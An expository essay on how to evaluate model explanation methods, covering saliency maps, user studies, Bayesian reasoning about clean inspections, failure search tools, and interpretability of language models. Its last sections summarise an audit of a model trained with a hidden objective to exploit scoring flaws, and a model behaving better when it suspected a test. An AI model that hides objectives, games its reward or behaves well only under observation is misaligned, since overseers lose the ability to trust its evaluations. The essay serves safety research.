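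The exercise still revealed patterns that a casual reader would have missed. Negative words had more predictable effects than positive ones. Zhou suggested this might be because reviewers try to be polite when they criticise a film (quoted in Zewe, 2022, *Unpacking black-box models*). Filler words sometimes had more influence than strong sentiment words, and their scores leaned positive. The classifier became more negative when SHAP masked these words and broke a sentence's grammar. So the unnatural fragments that cause problems for the proxy metrics can affect the explanations too.

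ExSum tests rules about a model's explanations, not about the model directly. If SHAP is wrong about the model, a valid rule accurately describes SHAP's mistakes, so SHAP needs a separate check of correctness. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because the model may be erratic, a single score per word may be too simple, or the person writing the rules may have missed a good one. The researchers took about three hours to write each set of rules, and finding out whether writing them improves anyone's decisions would require testing with other people and other models.

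### What happens when people use explanations

Zhou argues that explanation methods should ultimately be judged by user studies that realistically reproduce how people will use them. These studies are expensive, and some have needed thousands of participants. Results from one task, such as spotting fake reviews, may not carry over to another, such as predicting house prices. Two common study designs can also give misleadingly good results.

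The simplest test of an explanation is to ask people whether it was useful or made them trust the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared people's decisions with and without explanations on three datasets where the AI was about as accurate as the people. Help from the AI improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Zhou adds that participants' own ratings correlated poorly with their performance.

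Researchers still use such ratings. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) asked people to judge the reasoning that language models write out before answering, on criteria such as clarity and confidence. Reasoning that carried over better to other models received higher ratings. The ratings are some evidence of what readers prefer, but they don't test whether readers could predict what the model would do next.

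Asking people to predict the model's output is more objective, but an explanation can reveal that output. If a bird detector's map always highlighted the top half of the image when the model detected a bird and the bottom half when it didn't, participants could predict perfectly without learning how the model recognises birds. One remedy is to show explanations while people learn about the model and remove them for the test.

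In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and gave them two image models. One could detect trains and buses. The other had learned from wrongly labelled data and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the first model's answer.

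Some participants saw no explanations, and others saw maps from SmoothGrad, GradCAM or an "oracle", an artificial map that the researchers designed to point to the right answer. None of the maps produced a statistically significant improvement:

| Maps shown | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, learning only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
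| SmoothGrad, learning and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, learning only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, learning and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, learning only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, learning and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Seven groups of about six people provide only weak evidence that maps don't help. The margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a useful gain. Im and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and cite earlier studies in which some explanations did help. The oracle result is still striking because the problem there wasn't incorrect maps. Participants interpreted the maps in widely varying ways, even though simple rules had generated them.

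The written answers were mixed as well. About 42% of people who saw oracle maps noticed that one model tended to mistake other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps and 12.5% of those who saw real ones. On the blurring task, the maps seem to have distracted people. Five of the six people without maps mentioned the main pattern, that blurring didn't change the model's answer when it had found no train or bus, but only 12.5% of those with real maps did. Some participants with GradCAM maps instead offered elaborate theories, such as ones about the vehicle's angle.

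*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) isolated the effect of correctness in a larger experiment. It gave 200 people artificial time series, where neither background knowledge nor visual intuition could help, with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct by design. People predicted the model's output less accurately with 70% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Correctness therefore matters to users, but a method that gains a few points on a correctness metric may not help them.

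Studies that measure only the final decision can't easily show why an explanation failed. Zhou and colleagues suspected that misunderstanding was a major reason for the mostly negative results they knew of. Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studies this kind of question by asking people how they reason with feature attributions and turning their strategies into computer models. These models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning stand-ins did, so researchers can use them to find which strategies lead users to wrong decisions before running another large study.

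## What would make an explanation good evidence that a model is safe?

Zhou warns against certifying a model because its saliency maps show nothing wrong, since the method may have missed a fault.

Zhou cites a paper on safety assurance by Jia and colleagues (2021), *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Engineers usually assure a safety-critical system by checking it against a specification written in advance, but a learned model has no such specification. Jia and colleagues examined a system that advises clinicians on when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. They used explanations as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and concluded that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. Their evidence included a ranking of the model's most important features, which they compared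 with what clinicians would expect. By Zhou's standard, a match between the two shows only that the explanation is plausible.

### What a clean inspection is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean inspection should reassure us if we know how common the fault is and how often the inspection errs. Zhou doesn't give a figure for this, and the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of models rely on a dangerous shortcut, and an inspection catches 60% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the shortcut and 800 don't. The inspection passes 80 models with the shortcut and 720 without it, so 10% of the 800 models that pass have the shortcut.

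In general, if p is the share of models with the shortcut, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then:

P(shortcut | clean result) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If d equals a, this reduces to p, so the inspection hasn't changed our estimate of the risk. To bring the risk down to 1% in the example, d would have to be just over 96%. If someone reports only that the maps looked fine, without giving d, readers can't tell whether the remaining risk is 1%, 10% or still 20%.

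Zhou's dry run could be used to estimate d, though his attribution percentages are not detection rates. Developers would need to plant shortcuts in many models, mix in some clean ones, and ask the usual inspectors which are which. Showing with 95% confidence that d is high enough for a 1% risk would require the inspectors to examine about 80 models with planted shortcuts and miss none. The planted shortcuts would also have to be as hard to spot as natural ones.

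In his closing chapter, Zhou suggests combining several attribution methods as an idea for future work. The combination could have high recall, because the methods are unlikely to all miss the same feature, but it would also raise more false alarms. With the invented rates above, four methods that failed independently would all miss a shortcut only 2.6% of the time, and a clean result from all four would lower the risk to about 1%. At least one of them would also raise a false alarm on 34% of sound models. But independence is doubtful, because several methods in Zhou's experiments had trouble with the same thing, a watermark's absence. If all four always missed the same shortcuts, a clean result from all of them would lower the risk no more than a clean result from one.

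An inspection with a high average detection rate might still miss many of the faults that affect a smaller group of patients. Zhou's thesis cites two studies, by Balagopalan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, which found that explanation quality varies across inputs and is often worse for minority groups.

### Choosing which inputs to inspect

Even a perfect explanation method reveals nothing about an input that nobody examines. Developers usually explain examples from the test set, but an accurate model makes few confident errors there, and some apparent errors are really labelling mistakes. Zhou therefore argues for starting with a behaviour and searching for inputs that produce it.

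Booth, Zhou and colleagues built a tool for this, Bayes-TrEx, in 2021. The user defines the behaviour as a function and sets a target value. For confident errors, the function is the probability the model gives its predicted class when that class is wrong, and zero when it is right, and the target is 1. For ambivalence between two classes, the function is the difference between their probabilities, and the target is 0.

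Random sampling would rarely find such inputs, so Bayes-TrEx treats the search as a problem in Bayesian inference:

P(input | target) ∝ P(input) × P(target | input)

The first factor on the right is higher for realistic inputs, and the second is higher for inputs on which the model comes close to the target behaviour. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, then moves from input to input and spends most of its time where their product is high.

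The team tried this on classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing, and CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. On CLEVR they found errors that the classifier made with high confidence, and saliency maps suggested that one type arose because it misread certain small objects. They also measured the classifier's confidence after removing one object at a time, which tests that explanation without relying on another saliency map.

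In one case the search found nothing. As with a clean inspection, either no such inputs existed or the search missed them. To find out which, the researchers ran the analysis on a classifier that was always ambivalent between the digits 0 and 1, a check that few clean results get. They concluded that the original classifier had no ambivalent inputs of that kind.

RoCUS, from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), extends the method to robots. It searches for situations in which a robot's controller does something of interest, such as passing too close to an obstacle. One controller had to guide a robot arm to targets on a table with dividers. It succeeded every time when the researchers simulated only the hand, but less than 15% of the time with the whole arm. RoCUS sampled the targets that the arm got closest to, and all the successes were on the left of the divider. The arm's joints are asymmetric,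 so on the right its elbow or forearm tended to catch on an edge even though the hand was clear. Widening the safety margin around the obstacles from 10 cm to 20 cm greatly improved the success rate.

The engineers could test this explanation by changing the margin and running the robot again. The result would be much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map. But somebody still has to decide which behaviour to search for. The samples also don't show how often a failure will happen in use, because the search is designed to find failures.

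### Explanations of language models

A language model will explain its own answers when asked. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna, Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify 100 film reviews and score the importance of every word, either before or after giving its classification. They compared these self-explanations with occlusion and LIME on five proxy metrics, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

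No method was clearly best. When ChatGPT gave its verdict first, its own explanations and LIME's both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.20 for occlusion. Yet the methods differed greatly in which words they marked as important. Huang and colleagues suggest that the metrics may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist.

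They have some evidence for the first. They had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number. Deleting a single word from a review often left that number unchanged, which leaves little to measure for metrics that depend on small changes in the prediction. The importance scores were also coarse. Reviews averaged 18 words, but when ChatGPT explained before predicting, it used fewer than three distinct scores per review.

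Asking ChatGPT for explanations also changed its behaviour. It was right on 92% of reviews when it gave only a verdict, 88% when it explained afterwards and 85% when it explained first. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each prompt as creating a different model. This seems to mean that a safety assessor who adds a request for explanations may no longer be examining the system people will use.

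The study by Huang and colleagues doesn't meet Zhou's demand for ground truth. They considered retraining the model on data with planted features, but left this to future work because of the cost and their limited access to ChatGPT.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) came to a similar conclusion about three smaller models. The words the models picked out agreed well with human judgement but did not always describe the decision fully or accurately. Counterfactual explanations, in which the model rewrites a text so that its answer should change, did better. Anyone can run the new text to see whether the answer changes. Some rewrites fail, so each needs this check, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on what people find reasonable. This result fits Zhou's suggestion that researchers collect counterfactuals instead of single scores.

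Mechanistic interpretability looks further inside the model and tries to explain its computations in terms of its components. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides much of this work into the study of features and of circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model's internal activity encodes, such as whether a text is in French. A circuit is a pathway of components that together produce some behaviour.

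Studies of features also lack a ground truth to check against, and Rai and colleagues report that most use proxy measures that depend on the technique. Probing trains a small classifier to read a feature from the model's activity, and researchers judge it by the classifier's accuracy on new examples. That accuracy shows a correlation, but the model may never use the information. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers often judge it by how well they can reconstruct the original activity from the list. Some studies go further and change a feature's value while the model is running to see whether the output changes as expected.

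Researchers also have to label the features, which raises Zhou's worry about generalising from a few examples. In one study the review describes, people marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. This is rather like testing an ExSum rule only on the most striking cases, because it doesn't show what the neuron's weaker responses mean.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), again including Zhou, come closer to his standard in an EMNLP study of mental arithmetic. They asked where a language model does a sum when it must answer immediately, without writing out any steps. They stopped the early layers from doing any computation specific to the input, let information pass between words in only a few of the next layers, and forced the remaining computation to happen at the last position in the text. The model still answered with high accuracy.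 Their tests indicate that this reduced circuit is both sufficient and necessary for good performance, and it also worked in other models and with other ways of writing the problem.

These tests were done on the model itself, and their results could have gone the other way. Still, they mainly establish where and when the computation happens, which is less than knowing how the model calculates. The researchers also knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain. Rai and colleagues advise choosing behaviours that a model performs accurately, because it then probably has a circuit for them. This is sensible for research, but a safety assessor usually cares more about rare failures that nobody has yet seen.

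### Planted triggers and hidden objectives

Other critics have called for tests with known answers. Stephen Casper, who has long criticised weak evaluation in interpretability, worked with colleagues in 2023 on image classifiers containing trojans. A trojan is a planted trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer. They compared 16 attribution methods by how closely each method's map matched the trigger's true position. Most beat a simple edge detector most of the time, but only one consistently beat a blank map. This comparison can understate how useful the maps are, because a map can draw a person's attention to a trigger without matching its outline. Casper's deeper objection is that attribution only describes the inputs people already have. If none of them contains the trigger, no map will show it. He has therefore emphasised tools that construct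 revealing inputs, an idea similar to the one behind Bayes-TrEx.

Two works from 2025 extend these demands to mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Lee Sharkey, Casper and many others, asks researchers to treat their descriptions of a network as hypotheses to be validated. MIB, a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits and for finding where a model stores particular variables. For locating variables, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons.

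Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, are more hopeful. They think interpretability could become a way of evaluating models in its own right, by catching faults that benchmarks miss, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They don't cite Zhou, and draw instead on Karl Popper and on a 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, but they reach a similar verdict on present methods:

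| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on those.)

One of their examples is a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case the choice is correct. No experiment on similar texts can tell these two explanations apart. Zhou found the same problem with the dogs and birds whose backgrounds perfectly matched their labels, and the solution is similar. Researchers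 need data in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

This can happen with real safety features too. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used chat conversations to identify a feature linked to a model's refusals. The feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. An assessor who relied on such a feature to monitor refusals would need to know where it stops working.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to Zhou's unit test is an audit of a model with a planted objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders along with searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The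 fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

This shows that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability helped, because the three successful teams had both the training data and access to the model's internals. Four teams examining one model also can't give a reliable detection rate, or any false-alarm rate.

Anthropic also used interpretability in the safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often said it seemed to be in a test, so it may have been behaving well only for that reason. Researchers found internal representations linked to this suspicion, suppressed them and repeated some of the tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. This is good evidence that the representations affected behaviour, and it gave Anthropic a reason to trust the original test results somewhat less. But it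 doesn't show how many other hidden influences the same methods would have missed.

### Explanations as clues

An unreliable tool can still help people decide where to look. In the invented example, the inspection flags 200 of the 1,000 models, and 120 of those have the shortcut. A flag raises the probability that a model has the shortcut from 20% to 60%, which is enough to justify a closer look.

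Some evidence suggests that explanations help in this way. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that showing people which words most influenced a language classifier helped them write inputs that fooled it. They could easily confirm each success by running the classifier, so it didn't matter much whether the highlighted words were always the right ones. Similarly, Rai and colleagues consider visualisations of a model's internal activity useful for forming hypotheses, but warn that people can overgeneralise from them, so any claim needs further experiments.

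Follow-up tests would clear the 80 sound models that the inspection flagged by mistake, but they wouldn't catch the 80 faulty models that passed, because nobody would have a reason to test them.
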